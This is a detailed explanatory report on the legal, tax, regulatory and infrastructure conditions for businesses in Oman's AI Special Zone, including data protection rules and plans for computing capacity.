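Under Article 28, an enterprise pays no customs duty on goods it brings in to build, equip or run its business. The exemption covers machinery, tools, vehicles, spare parts and raw materials, among other things, whether they come from abroad or from elsewhere in Oman. The enterprise may not use or dispose of the goods for any other purpose unless OPAZ approves and it pays the duty. KPMG's summary, that goods entering or leaving the zones carry no customs duty, leaves out this condition. The condition matters to data centres because they replace their servers every few years and often sell the old ones.

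Most imports into Oman are subject to a 5 per cent duty, the common rate in the customs union of the six Gulf monarchies, but computers and chips are probably already exempt. Oman takes part in the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, whose members agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors and much telecommunications equipment. If Oman's tariff follows that commitment, companies would save nothing under Article 28 on the servers and AI chips that make up most of the cost of a modern AI data centre.

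Servers and chips are already duty-free, but Article 28 would save a data centre the 5 per cent duty on generators, transformers, cooling machines and other equipment. A data centre that imported RO 7 million of servers and chips and RO 3 million of this other equipment would make a one-time saving of RO 150,000. If the servers and chips carried the duty as well, the saving would be RO 500,000. A robotics workshop could save a larger share of its import costs, because its motors, metal parts and machine tools are less likely to be duty-free.

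Under Article 29, companies pay no customs duty on products they export from the zone to other countries. This helps manufacturers, but most AI companies deliver their work over the internet, and customs duty applies to physical goods. The exemption does not cover sales to the rest of Oman. The law defines the country's customs territory as everything outside the zones, so a robot built in the zone and sold to a factory in Sohar would probably count as an import. OPAZ's board must issue a customs system for special economic zones, which has to cover such sales.

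Article 14 lets companies bring goods into a zone temporarily for repair or manufacture and then return them, and OPAZ says no customs duty is due on these goods for a set period. A workshop in the AI zone could therefore repair a machine from a Muscat factory without either business paying customs duty.

### Value added tax and payments abroad

Oman charges 5 per cent VAT on most goods and services, and neither Articles 27 to 29 nor the April decree mentions it. Companies in some older zones do have VAT relief. In 2023, before the Zones Law, Oxford Business Group's *Unlocking growth* listed "zero value-added tax" among the incentives in OPAZ's zones. However, the relief seems to depend on a zone's formal classification as a "Special Zone", the term that Oman's VAT rules use. An OPAZ headline names Duqm, Salalah, Sohar and Al Mazunah as the zones with that classification.

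The AI Special Zone is not among those four, despite its similar name. The Tax Authority may add it, as it may add Rawdah and Dhahirah, but until then companies in the zone can expect to pay VAT as they would elsewhere in Oman.

Zero-rating would in any case save a company much less than the 5 per cent VAT rate, because a company registered for VAT can normally reclaim what it pays on its purchases. The tax mainly ties up cash until the refund arrives. On equipment worth RO 10 million, the VAT would be RO 500,000. If the refund took six months and the company's cost of capital were 8 per cent a year, the delay would cost RO 20,000.

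Payments to foreign suppliers could be a bigger expense. StackCue warns of a 10 per cent withholding tax on royalties and service fees, which an Omani company deducts from payments abroad and hands to the Tax Authority. An AI start-up may pay foreign companies for software, access to a model or technical advice. The better reading of Article 27 is that the withholding tax still applies, unless a tax treaty lowers it, because the article exempts the enterprise in the zone and the tax is on the foreign supplier's income. One could argue that Article 27 removes the tax because it is part of the Income Tax Law.

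Suppliers often insist on receiving their full price, so a company would have to pay RO 1.11 million for a supplier to receive RO 1 million after a 10 per cent deduction. The extra RO 111,000 is more than a third of the yearly income tax saving in the earlier example. A company elsewhere in Muscat would face the same charge, but a start-up in the zone would owe it even in years when it made no profit and so saved nothing from the exemption.

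## Who may own, build and work in the zone, and who runs it?

A foreign company may own all of its business in the AI Special Zone. It needs a licence and land from OPAZ, permits for its foreign staff and as many Omani employees as OPAZ's board requires. Many of the ownership and investment rights also exist elsewhere in Oman. The zone mainly adds a deadline for work permits, a firmer ban on nationalisation and a single authority for most paperwork. A manager appointed by the board will run the zone day to day, but the Zones Law gives that manager few rights of its own.

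### Ownership and capital

Article 8 of the Zones Law lets non-Omanis own all of an enterprise's capital. *Enacts law of special economic zones and free zones* (2025), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, lists this among the law's new provisions. This changes little for most AI companies, because Oman's Foreign Capital Investment Law of 2019 already allows full foreign ownership outside the zones, except in activities on a "negative list". The law firm KKMP gives hairdressing, tailoring, laundry, car repair and photocopying as examples from that list, none of which is close to AI.

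Some industry-specific laws still require Omani shareholders. According to KKMP, the Commercial Agencies Law requires a company that acts as an agent for foreign companies to be at least 51 per cent Omani-owned, although in practice the figure is 30 per cent. That law does not apply to enterprises in the zones, so a company that wants to sell a foreign developer's AI models in Oman could gain more from the zone than one that writes its own software. It may also open a representative office elsewhere in Muscat, but ordinary Omani law limits what that office can do.

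OPAZ's board may waive the minimum capital that the Commercial Companies Law requires. OPAZ explains in its memorandum that it will still check whether the investor can carry out the project, so companies without money cannot use the waiver to enter the zone.

### The licence and the late regulation

The company applies for its licence through the "one-stop shop", an online system that also handles land, permits and certificates. The executive regulation allows the system to issue licences automatically after software has checked the documents, according to Times of Oman's *Executive Regulations issued for Special Economic Zones and Free Zones Law* (2026). That should work well for standard businesses, but an AI company may wait longer because the decree does not define an AI project and a document check cannot settle whether a company's work belongs in the zone.

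The regulation came late. The decree that issued the Zones Law on 7 April 2025 gave the chairman of OPAZ's board one year to produce it. OPAZ (2025) reported that the board had approved a draft by 1 December 2025, four months before the deadline. The chairman at the time, Ali bin Masoud Al Sunaidi, had done similar work as commerce minister, when he issued the detailed rules for the 2019 foreign investment law, according to Oman Observer's *Executive regulations of Oman's Foreign Capital Investment Law unveiled* (2020).

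On 12 January 2026, however, the Sultan decreed the appointment of Qais Al Yousef to lead OPAZ (translated in Decree, 2026), and on 1 March he gave OPAZ a new statute. Either change could have delayed the draft. The regulation was public by 16 September, just over five months after the deadline. Decree's *Decision 81/2026 Issuing the Executive Regulation* (2026) bears that date.

The older zones could manage without it because their existing rules stayed in force wherever they did not conflict with the new law. The AI Special Zone, which the Sultan founded about three weeks after the deadline, had no earlier rules of its own.

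### Land and buildings

OPAZ must show investors the available land and buildings. Investors choose what suits their project and get either a lease or a usufruct. OPAZ describes a usufruct as a right in the property itself, which the investor must register and can sell or mortgage. A lease is a personal right that the tenant must register only in certain cases, such as when the lease is long. A start-up that needs a few desks can manage with a lease, but a data-centre company would probably want a usufruct because a bank can accept it as security for a loan.

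It is less clear who the landlord will be. OPAZ's board approves leases of state land, but Afouq's announced licence appears to cover the whole site, so tenants may end up signing contracts with Afouq. Under Article 32, nobody may end a lease or usufruct on property "allocated to the enterprise" except in cases set by law or by a court ruling. This protection clearly covers property allocated by OPAZ, but it may not cover a sublease from a private developer. A careful tenant would ask for the same protection in the contract.

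A real estate developer gets only a usufruct over its land, but foreigners who buy offices or homes from it own them outright. The developer must keep buyers' advance payments in a separate account that its other creditors cannot seize. It must also meet a 20 per cent project threshold before marketing unfinished units, according to *Oman sets 20% threshold for off-plan marketing* (Al Maashani, 2026). These rules may not matter much in Seeb, because companies usually rent laboratories, incubators and flexible offices like those planned there.

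### Foreign staff

OPAZ has five working days to decide on a work permit for a foreign employee. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the permit as granted, and if it refuses, it must give reasons. These rules could help an AI company that has to recruit engineers abroad.

The deadline does not cover visas. The zone's passport office, which belongs to the police, issues them, and Article 22 sets it no time limit. An engineer could therefore receive a work permit by default and still be waiting for a visa.

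Foreign investors and property owners can get residence for themselves, their spouses, their parents and their children. The conditions are in the executive regulation, which OPAZ had to coordinate with the police.

Article 37 also lets enterprises lend or transfer workers to one another, within a zone or between zones, under rules that OPAZ's board sets. Small companies could use this to share a specialist none of them could afford full-time.

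### Omani staff and local suppliers

OPAZ previously monitored whether companies employed the required share of Omanis, according to its compliance guide for Duqm, *القوانين واللوائح المرتبطة بقسم تنظيم الالتزام*. The board now sets that share, and it also approves the rules for foreign workers' permits and the fees for recruiting them. It therefore influences how many foreigners a company can hire and how much each one costs.

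No required share of Omani staff appears to have been published for the AI Special Zone. Across OPAZ's zones and industrial cities, 30,289 of 79,202 workers were Omani in mid-2025, or 38 per cent, according to OPAZ's *Duqm Economist Magazine releases 41st edition* (2025). That average includes factories and ports, so it is a weak guide to what the board will require of an AI company. A high share would be hardest to meet for a small research team that needs experienced engineers at once, and easier for a training centre or a sales office.

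Companies probably cannot use the five-day rule to avoid the staffing rate, because employing too few Omanis would give OPAZ an obvious reason to refuse their next permit.

Companies may also face pressure to buy from Omani suppliers and do more of their work in the country, which officials call "local content". *Economic zones sharpen focus on local content* (Prabhu, 2026) reported in October that Oman is placing greater emphasis on this in the zones. A data centre would find this difficult because its servers and chips come from abroad, and the construction, maintenance and security it could buy locally make up a much smaller part of its costs. A software company buys few goods, so its local contribution would be mostly salaries.

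### Profits, property and the risk of losing a licence

The company may send its profits abroad without restriction, along with the proceeds if its owners sell or close the business. The state may not nationalise it. Only a court can order its property seized, frozen or confiscated, except where the state is collecting unpaid tax. That exception could apply even to a company exempt from income tax, since it could still owe VAT or the top-up tax.

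Before OPAZ suspends or cancels a licence, it must warn the company, let it respond and give it time to fix the problem. A company that has not yet opened may be less secure. Under Article 11, it automatically loses its licence if it misses its starting date, and the law does not make clear how the duty to warn applies in that case.

A company that loses its licence must also clear its land at its own expense. If it fails to in time, OPAZ may remove the buildings or use them itself. The cost could be large for the owner of a data centre, though a small office tenant would have little to remove.

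### What a company elsewhere in Oman already has

The table compares the zone with the rest of Oman for a foreign company.

| | In the AI Special Zone | Elsewhere in Oman |
|---|---|---|
| Full foreign ownership | Yes | Yes, in most activities |
| Omani shareholders in a commercial agency | Not required | 51 per cent by law, 30 per cent in practice |
| State land | Lease or usufruct under the board's rules | Lease or usufruct under the general land laws |
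| Foreign workers' permits | From OPAZ, granted by default after five working days | From the Ministry of Labour |
| Sending profits abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Nationalisation | Forbidden | Allowed with fair compensation |

The ban on nationalisation is the clearest legal difference, and OPAZ says it is stronger than the protection in Oman's other legislation. It probably matters more to the owner of an expensive data centre than to a software company, whose main assets are its staff and code. For most AI companies, the work permits would make more difference if OPAZ keeps to the deadline and the police issue visas at a similar speed.

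### Strategic projects

Article 26 offers better terms to enterprises with a "strategic project". OPAZ's board can give such an enterprise a single approval to establish, operate and manage the project, and this approval takes effect without further steps. The Council of Ministers can then add advantages, incentives and facilities that are not in any law, if the board proposes them. The chapter's title mentions additional exemptions but the article does not, so it is doubtful whether the Council could use this power to lengthen a tax exemption.

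In September 2026, Oman set a general minimum investment of RO 10 million ($26 million) for strategic projects in the zones (Al Maashani, 2026, *RO10 million threshold for strategic projects*). The rules under the foreign investment law use the same figure. According to OPAZ, those rules also require a project to transfer knowledge or modern technology, give 10 per cent of its work to small and medium-sized companies, and buy Omani products for at least 10 per cent of the goods it needs. A data centre might struggle to meet the requirement for Omani products if the zones adopted it.

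The word "general" suggests that some projects can qualify with less money, and technology firms would be likely candidates. Al Yousef said the criteria would let OPAZ deal with projects according to their nature and economic effect, Times of Oman reported. In its 2025 memorandum, OPAZ also suggested criteria other than size, including exports, foreign financing, use of Omani labour and location in particular zones. The location criterion would help most in Seeb, because OPAZ could use it to treat small AI projects there as strategic. These statements allow for an exception but do not create one, so a start-up cannot rely on one.

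Few companies in the zone would reach the RO 10 million minimum. Afouq expects investment of RO 106 million in the whole zone, enough for only ten projects of that size.

### Who decides what

Royal Decree 39/2026 gave OPAZ much of its current authority over the zones. OPAZ called the decree a pivotal step for the business environment and governance, according to Oman Observer's *Royal Decree strengthens economic and free zones framework in Oman*. The table lists the decisions that matter most to a company.

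| Body | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| OPAZ's board | Appoints the zone manager; sets land rules, rents, fees and the share of Omani staff |
| OPAZ's administration | Issues licences and work permits; supervises companies and the zone manager |
| The ministry | Coordinates with the board on the zone manager |
| Zone manager | Manages, operates and develops the zone |
| Police | Run customs; issue visas and residence permits |
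| Ministry of Labour | Coordinates with the board on work permits and Omani staffing |
| Finance minister and ministry | Grant the income tax exemption; approve rents and fees |
| Council of Ministers | Grants extra benefits to strategic projects |

The board also sets building and planning standards in coordination with the housing ministry, approves environmental rules in coordination with the Environment Authority, and organises municipal services. The disadvantage of giving one body so much authority is that a company in dispute over its rent, building plans and staffing would face the same body in all three cases.

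The 2026 statute also lets anyone with an interest ask to see OPAZ's documents and records about the zones, for a fee. OPAZ can refuse if disclosure would harm the zones, the companies in them, investors or the public interest, but it must give reasons. A prospective tenant could use this right to ask whether the board has formally appointed Afouq, and on what terms.

Although the ministry leads Oman's AI policy, it has the weakest position of the public bodies in the table. The April decree and the Zones Law give it no say in decisions about the zone beyond a part in appointing the manager. It could still have considerable informal influence, because OPAZ needs its technical knowledge to judge AI projects.

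### Is the zone manager an "operator"?

The Zones Law uses the term "operator" only for free zones, so on an ordinary reading the manager of the AI Special Zone is not an operator. The manager may therefore have to pay income tax, because the exemption covers only enterprises and operators. Article III of the April decree does not clearly exempt the manager either. In Decree's translation, it grants the incentives to "projects" and does not mention the manager.

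The manager could reasonably count as an operator anyway. The law's definitions apply "unless the context requires otherwise", and Article 2 requires the founding decree of every zone, including special economic zones, to specify the benefits of both the operator and the enterprises. The law therefore seems to assume that a special economic zone can have an operator. The manager in Seeb would also do much the same work as the operator of a free zone.

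The narrower reading is more convincing. Articles 17 and 34 give certain decisions to OPAZ or its board, or to the operator, "as the case may be", which suggests that OPAZ itself fills the role where there is no free zone. OPAZ's memorandum refers to "the operator of the free zone". Its announcement of the executive regulation, as reported by Times of Oman, again listed free-zone operators separately from those who manage, operate and develop special economic zones.

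The executive regulation alone is unlikely to close the gap. It can set out how to apply for the exemption, but it cannot contradict a law, so it probably could not extend the exemption to anyone Article 27 leaves out. A new royal decree could do so.

The manager's safest course is still to get a licence as an enterprise. Afouq could argue that renting out laboratories and offices is a project in the zone like any other, but that argument would be weaker if Afouq built offices to sell, because that is real estate development. Without the exemption, Afouq would owe RO 150,000 in tax on every RO 1 million of profit, and it might try to recover some of the tax through higher rents.

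The manager's other rights are uncertain for the same reason. The chapter on special economic zones does not give the manager the land rights of a free-zone operator, which can even mortgage its usufruct. In free zones, OPAZ's chairman determines what enterprises pay the operator, but the chapter has no equivalent rule for the manager. The ban on nationalisation protects enterprises, so it would protect the manager only if the manager is one. OPAZ intends to give zone managers "the widest possible scope of executive powers", within the limits of the law and their agreements. In Seeb, OPAZ and the manager will therefore have to settle in their agreement who collects the rent, who provides the services and what happens to the tenants' leases if OPAZ replaces the manager.

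## Are the rules for AI and data different inside the zone?

An AI company in the zone is subject to the same AI and data rules as one elsewhere in Oman, because neither the Zones Law nor the founding decree exempts AI systems or personal data from general Omani law. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins also concluded that the decree "does not introduce specific artificial intelligence regulation".

By contrast, Omani law does not apply in the country's new financial centre, which has its own courts, according to Decree's *The Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat* (2026). The Sultan issued a separate decree on 10 November 2026 to extend the government's top-up tax to the centre (translated in Decree, 2026). The tax applies in the AI Special Zone without a separate decree.

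Oman's general employment rules prohibit companies from hiring foreign software engineers, and Decree's post on the zone says the ban applies there too. If so, it could restrict an AI company more than any data rule. OPAZ issues the zone's work permits, but the Zones Law does not expressly lift the ban.

### The data protection law

The strictest rules are in the Personal Data Protection Law, which the Sultan issued in February 2022 and amended in September 2026. Decree (2022) gives the amended text in English. The ministry enforces the law and issued its executive regulation in January 2024. That regulation covers consent, permits, transfers abroad and data breaches, according to Clyde & Co's *Oman issues Executive Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law* (2024). The ministry later extended the deadline for compliance to 5 February 2026, so full enforcement began less than three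 months before the Sultan founded the zone.

The law applies to "controllers" (companies and other legal persons that process personal data or have it processed) and to the "processors" that work for them. Since September, it has covered the data of people in Oman wherever the processing takes place, so a company cannot avoid the law by putting its servers in the zone, or even in another country. The law firm CMS notes in *Oman updates its Personal Data Protection Law* that this is broader than the European Union's rule, which covers foreign companies only in certain circumstances.

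A company needs a person's explicit consent to process their data or change the purpose of processing. The amendments allow four exceptions: a legal obligation, a contract with the person, data that is lawfully public, and a vital interest of someone the company cannot contact. The exception for public data could help developers who train models on material from the internet. There is no general exception for a company's "legitimate interests", which European companies often rely on when they lack consent.

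Sensitive data, including health, genetic and biometric data, also requires a permit from the ministry.

Article 14 comes closest to a rule on AI. It covers "automated processing", which software does with little or no human involvement. Companies that use it must protect privacy and avoid harming people. Anyone may object to a resulting decision, and a human must then take part in the review. CMS expects this to matter most in areas such as recruitment, credit and insurance. A start-up in the zone that sold software for screening job applicants in Oman would have to plan for such reviews.

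The fines vary widely:

| Duty | Fine for a violation |
|---|---|
| Obtain explicit consent | RO 500 to 2,000 |
| Erase data when its purpose ends; appoint a data protection officer; cooperate with the ministry | RO 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Assess risks; protect people affected by automated processing | RO 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Obtain a permit for sensitive data; report breaches; keep data confidential | RO 15,000 to 20,000 |
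| Follow the limits on transfers abroad | RO 100,000 to 500,000 |

The largest fine is about $1.3 million, but a company might not face one that large. Article 30 sets a separate range of RO 5,000 to 100,000 for a company whose director or manager commits an offence in its name, and it is unclear whether this replaces the other fines or adds to them.

Other sanctions could harm an AI company more. The ministry may order it to erase data or permanently stop processing, and a court may confiscate the tools used in an offence, which could include servers.

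### The national AI policy

The ministry issued its Public Policy for Safe and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence on 1 April 2025. According to Trowers & Hamlins, the policy gives public bodies and private companies guidance on principles such as accountability, transparency and social responsibility. It covers AI systems throughout their life cycle, and the ministry and industry regulators oversee compliance.

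That oversight probably carries no penalties. *Oman's National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a Decree post about the earlier draft, described such policies as non-binding instructions with no fines and no real means of enforcement. The final version has the same legal form, but it could still bind a company indirectly if a government customer wrote the principles into a contract.

A private company in Oman must follow the data protection law, but it probably doesn't have to follow the AI policy. Ali Al Shidhani, the ministry's under-secretary for communications and information technology, said in July 2026 that "governance is mandatory", according to Oman Observer's *Triple-hub Digital Triangle to anchor Oman’s AI ecosystem*. He was speaking about AI in general at a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

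### Keeping data in Oman

Oman has no general rule that personal data must stay in the country. The data protection law permits transfers abroad under conditions in its executive regulation, but prohibits them if they would harm the person or if the company processed the data unlawfully.

Government data is subject to tighter limits. Under the ministry's Circular 6/2024, government bodies should favour processing personal data in Oman, and they need approval from the state's Cyber Defence Centre (which Trowers & Hamlins calls the Electronic Defence Centre) before sending it abroad. The circular binds only government bodies, but it covers their contracts with outside processors, so an AI company working for a ministry can expect the same limits in its contract.

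On 1 January 2026, the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority announced separate regulations for telecommunications, intended to bring the development, testing and hosting of the industry's digital systems into Oman (*Regulations Issued for the Development, Testing, and Operation of Digital Systems*, 2026). A start-up that built a customer-service system for an Omani telephone company would probably have to keep the whole project in the country.

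These limits are awkward for companies that rely on foreign AI models. In the Oman Observer's *Omani firms can adopt AI while keeping data at home* (2026), Cynthia Layous, a sales manager at Google Cloud, acknowledged that Google's Gemini models were not available from within Oman but said customers could store their data in Muscat while the cloud processed it. This may satisfy a rule about storage, but the data protection law counts transmission as processing and limits transfers separately. A company that sends personal data to a model abroad therefore still has to meet those limits.

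The residency rules could bring customers to a data centre in the zone, since it could run models inside Oman. A data centre anywhere else in the country would have the same advantage.

A cloud company in the zone would also need a licence from the telecommunications regulator, unless the regulator exempted it. *Oman* (2026), from the legal publisher LexisNexis, describes a three-year licence with fees of RO 100 to 1,000. The fees are small, but the licence could weaken the company's claim to the income tax exemption, which excludes telecommunications services.

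### Is there an AI law?

Oman had no general AI law by early December 2026, and no bill for one appears to have been published. Two new technology laws apply in the zone. The Sultan replaced the 2011 Cybercrime Law by decree on 1 June, a month after he founded the zone (translated in Decree, 2026).

On 18 November, he also replaced the 2002 Telecommunications Law with a law that covers both telecommunications and information technology, according to Decree (2026). The regulator is now the Telecommunications and Information Technology Regulatory Authority, and its wider remit could give it more influence over AI services. The decree that issued the law does not mention AI. Existing regulations that are compatible with the law stay in force until the regulator issues new ones.

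### Training a medical model on Omani patients

Suppose a company in the zone wants to train a model to detect eye disease from Omani patients' scans and medical histories, then sell the service to clinics abroad. Oman already has a national AI project to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, and hopes to export the technology, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy's *Oman launches first artificial intelligence zone, accelerates towards digital economy*.

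The company would need the ministry's permit before processing any of the records, because they are health data. OPAZ's licence would not replace this permit. The law's existing exceptions, which cover a company's own staff data and required security cameras, would not apply.

It would also need the patients' explicit consent. They gave their data to a hospital for treatment, and training a commercial product is a new purpose. The contract exception might cover the hospital's care of a patient but would be hard to apply to another company's model. A guardian would have to approve the use of a child's data, unless the processing was in the child's best interest. Collecting consent for old records could be slow, and the model might be less accurate for the kinds of patients who were hardest to reach.

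The law does not apply to scientific research by authorised bodies, as long as the published work does not identify anyone. A university hospital could use this exemption to study whether the model works. The exemption is much less likely to cover a company that sells the model, even if the training began as research.

Using anonymous records would be safer. The law covers only data that identifies a person or makes them identifiable, so it would not apply to records that nobody could trace back to a patient. But removing a name is often not enough, because a rare diagnosis and a few dates can identify someone. Anonymising the records also counts as processing health data, so whoever did it would still need a permit and a legal basis.

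After training, the company would have to erase any personal data it no longer needed for the stated purpose. It might want that data later to retrain the model or to prove to a foreign regulator how the model was built, so its consent form should include those uses from the start. If a patient later withdrew consent, that would not make the earlier training unlawful, but the company would have to leave the patient's records out of the next version.

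The transfer rules depend on how the company serves its foreign customers:

- **The model stays in Seeb.** Foreign clinics send their scans to the zone and receive the results. The Omani records do not leave the country, so there is no transfer of patient data unless the model's answers reveal it.
- **The company copies the model to servers abroad.** This is probably not a transfer of personal data if nobody can recover patient details from the model. If someone can, the company may be exporting health data.
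- **The company trains the model abroad.** Sending identifiable records to a foreign data centre is a transfer, and the company must meet the regulation's conditions. If a government body holds the records, it also needs the Cyber Defence Centre's approval.

The first arrangement is the simplest under Omani law. The amended law covers people in Oman, so it does not appear to protect the foreign patients whose scans arrive in Seeb. Their own countries' laws may protect them, and may also restrict whether the clinics can send the scans.

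In the third arrangement, a company that fails to get consent could face a much larger fine if it then sends the records abroad. The fine for missing consent is at most RO 2,000, but the law also prohibits the transfer of unlawfully processed data, and the fine for sending such data abroad starts at RO 100,000.

### Could the zone have a regulatory sandbox?

The promised roadmap for the zone will include a governance framework. The framework could provide for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test products under relaxed rules for a limited time, but officials do not appear to have announced plans for one.

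The roadmap by itself could not override a law or a royal decree, so the legal act needed would depend on what the trial relaxed:

| Rule to relax | Act probably needed |
|---|---|
| The AI policy | A decision by the ministry |
| The permit for health data | A decision by the minister, within the executive regulation |
| Cloud licensing rules | New rules from the regulator, within the telecommunications and IT law |
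| Consent, erasure or human review | A royal decree |

Article 5 bis, which the Sultan added in September, lets the minister specify further cases in which companies may process sensitive data without a permit. CMS suggests that these decisions could also add grounds for processing data without consent. The text supports a narrower reading, because Article 5 bis creates exceptions to the permit rule in Article 5, while the consent rule and its exceptions are in separate articles. A company in a trial might therefore not need a permit but still need every patient's consent.

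The Council of Ministers can grant extra "facilities" to strategic projects, but this power is a weak basis for a regulatory sandbox. It does not clearly let the Council remove the rights of patients or customers, and few start-ups would meet the minimum investment.

A royal decree could change the data protection law itself or add a special provision to the zone's founding decree. Changing the law can take months. The State Council, the appointed chamber of Majlis Oman, examined the September amendments in March, according to LexisNexis. The elected Shura Council was reportedly considering them in May, and they took effect on 7 September.

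The ministry and OPAZ could start a more modest scheme without a new law. They could give companies early advice, supply artificial patient records for testing, and handle permit applications faster. This would leave people's rights intact and could save start-ups much of the time they spend working out what the rules require.

### Lighter or stricter rules

The main argument for lighter rules is that consent and permit requirements are a burden. Trowers & Hamlins notes that Oman relies more on consent than the United Arab Emirates' federal data law does, and requires permits that the Emirati law does not. A large company can pay lawyers to handle these requirements, but a start-up with a few employees might train its model elsewhere.

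A review by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, recommended that Oman regulate AI more strictly, with compulsory assessments of the ethical and social effects of AI systems, a legal framework for liability when they cause harm, and regulation of deepfakes, according to Oman Observer. At present, a patient injured by a faulty medical model would have to rely on Oman's general law to claim against its maker.

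Oman Observer reported that Mohammed al Tamami, co-founder of the company Mamun, listed regulation and data governance among AI's needs, alongside computing power, energy and capital. His list supports clear rules more than light ones. Decree also wrote that it expected the zone's appeal to AI companies to depend on factors beyond the law, such as infrastructure and services.

Waiving consent might not help the medical company much. Foreign hospitals may ask how it obtained its training data, and a model built on records patients never agreed to share would be harder to sell. A quick, predictable decision on its health data permit would be more useful, but the five-day deadline for foreign workers' permits does not apply to the ministry's decision on health data.

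## Where would the zone's computing power come from?

The AI Special Zone has no computers yet, so its first tenants would probably have to rent computing power from data centres elsewhere in Oman or abroad. Afouq plans to include a data centre and cloud infrastructure, Oman Observer reported, but does not expect to start building the first phase until late 2027. The site has room for a medium-sized data centre at most, and the investment Afouq expects would pay for a smaller one. Investors have proposed much larger data centres in other parts of Oman but have not announced any link to the zone.

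### What AI companies need

Most AI models run on specialised chips that do a very large number of simple calculations at once. One of the latest chips needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the server and network around it. That is roughly what a kettle uses, but the chip runs day and night. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling as well as power. It also needs fast network links to its customers.

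Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on the same calculation for weeks. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast links and usually sit in the same place, which can be far from the model's users. The biggest sites use as much electricity as a city. Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

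Running a finished model is easier to spread across machines, because each user's request can go to a different machine. A small model fits on a single chip. Many start-ups also adapt an existing model to their own data, and a server with eight chips can often do this in hours or days. Such a server uses about 16 kilowatts, so even a small data centre could meet the needs of many start-ups.

### How much the site could hold

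An AI data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, gives an idea of how much computing would fit in Seeb. The centre, developed by Khazna, has a planned capacity of 100 megawatts and an area of 100,000 square metres, according to MEED's *UAE’s Khazna acquires land for 200MW Dammam data centre*. That is 1 megawatt per 1,000 square metres. At the same density, a data centre filling the whole AI Special Zone would have a capacity of about 104 megawatts.

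Afouq also plans offices, laboratories, incubators and training rooms, so the data centre will get only part of the land. The table shows three possible shares, assuming that all the power in the Ajman figure is for computers and that each chip needs 2 kilowatts and costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network.

| Share of the site | Power for computers | AI chips | Cost of the chips |
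|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10.4 megawatts | 5,200 | $208 million |
| 20 per cent | 20.8 megawatts | 10,400 | $416 million |
| 30 per cent | 31.2 megawatts | 15,600 | $624 million |

The power figures are rough because the 100,000 square metres in Ajman could be land or floor space. If it is floor space, the same computers would take up less than 100,000 square metres of land in buildings of several storeys, and more in low buildings with open ground around them.

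Money is likely to limit the data centre before land does. Afouq expects the whole zone to attract $275 million, and the chips for the smallest data centre in the table would take three-quarters of that. A consortium led by the Omani investment group Mubbadrah plans to spend $3 billion on a data centre of up to 400 megawatts, according to TradeArabia's *Mubbadrah consortium plans $3bn AI data centre facility in Oman* (2026). At full capacity, that is $7.5 million per megawatt, too little to include a full set of modern AI chips. At that price, the building for the smallest data centre would cost $78 million, bringing the total with chips to $286 million, more than the whole zone is expected to attract.

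A data centre of about 3 megawatts would fit Afouq's plans better. On the same assumptions, it would cost about $80 million and hold 1,500 chips. That would be enough for many start-ups to adapt and run models, but not for a company to train a model that could compete with the world's best. The zone could have a bigger data centre if a cloud company invested its own money and Afouq's estimate didn't include that investment.

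### The Oman Digital Triangle

The government's largest plan for computing power is the Oman Digital Triangle, which would link data-centre sites at Duqm, Barka (on the coast west of Seeb) and Sur (at the eastern tip of the country). Muscat Daily listed these sites in September 2025, when the ministry announced the triangle and the AI zone as separate projects.

Oman signed an agreement that month with the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a Washington-based organisation that describes itself as a think tank. IDCA is to draw up a national roadmap, technical standards and training for digital infrastructure, and to launch the triangle, according to Oman Observer's *Oman, IDCA sign agreement to launch world’s first Oman Digital Triangle*. The report describes the planned capacities as "GW-scale" but gives no budget or opening date.

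The agreement does not appear to provide money for construction. IDCA said it would work with sovereign wealth funds, venture capital firms and family offices on investment strategies, according to IntelliNews' *Oman, US-based IDCA sign pact to launch global first 'Digital Triangle'* (2025). This suggests the partners still had to find investors.

The partners' claim that the triangle is the first of its kind in the world is promotional. Large cloud companies have linked separate data centres for years so that one can take over if another fails. The IntelliNews text is a press release that marks "Digital Triangle" as IDCA's trademark, so Oman could be the first country with a Digital Triangle simply because of the name. The minister's description of the triangle as the largest AI hub project in the world has even less support, since the partners have not published a firm capacity.

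The project seems to have made little visible progress since then. In January 2026 the minister was still describing what the triangle "aims to develop", according to Oman Observer's *AI emerges as key growth segment in Oman* (2026). Capacity's *Oman and Jordan race to lead Middle East’s AI and data centre* called it a concept. In July the ministry's under-secretary said Oman was developing three hubs "with gigawatt capacity", Oman Observer reported. He could have meant 1 gigawatt in total or at each site. There appears to be no public record of a data centre finished under the triangle's name at any of the three sites.

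Officials present the triangle as a place for large data centres and the AI zone as a place for people to develop products. Start-ups in Seeb could use computers in Barka, but the government has not announced any reserved capacity, lower prices or direct connection for the zone's tenants.

### Al Khadra Digital

The most prominent new data-centre project is in Salalah, which is about 850 kilometres from Muscat and is not one of the triangle's three sites. On 23 October 2026, MEED's *UK’s Yamna to build $1.3bn AI data centre in Salalah* reported that Yamna, a British green-energy developer, planned to build it. The next day, *$1.3 bn Al Khadra Digital project to bolster Oman’s AI hub ambitions* (Prabhu, 2026) covered a project of the same value. Given the matching sums and dates, Al Khadra Digital is very likely Yamna's Salalah project.

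Yamna is new to data centres. In 2024 its consortium with EDF and J-POWER, two large electricity companies, won the right to develop a hydrogen project in Dhofar, the governorate around Salalah. The consortium plans about 4.5 gigawatts of wind and solar power there, according to Oman Observer's *Yamna boosts Oman’s hydrogen advantage*. In April 2026 Yamna announced that it would also build data centres powered by renewable energy and batteries, with hydrogen in some places. Its experience in energy should help with the power supply, but it still has to find customers for the computers.

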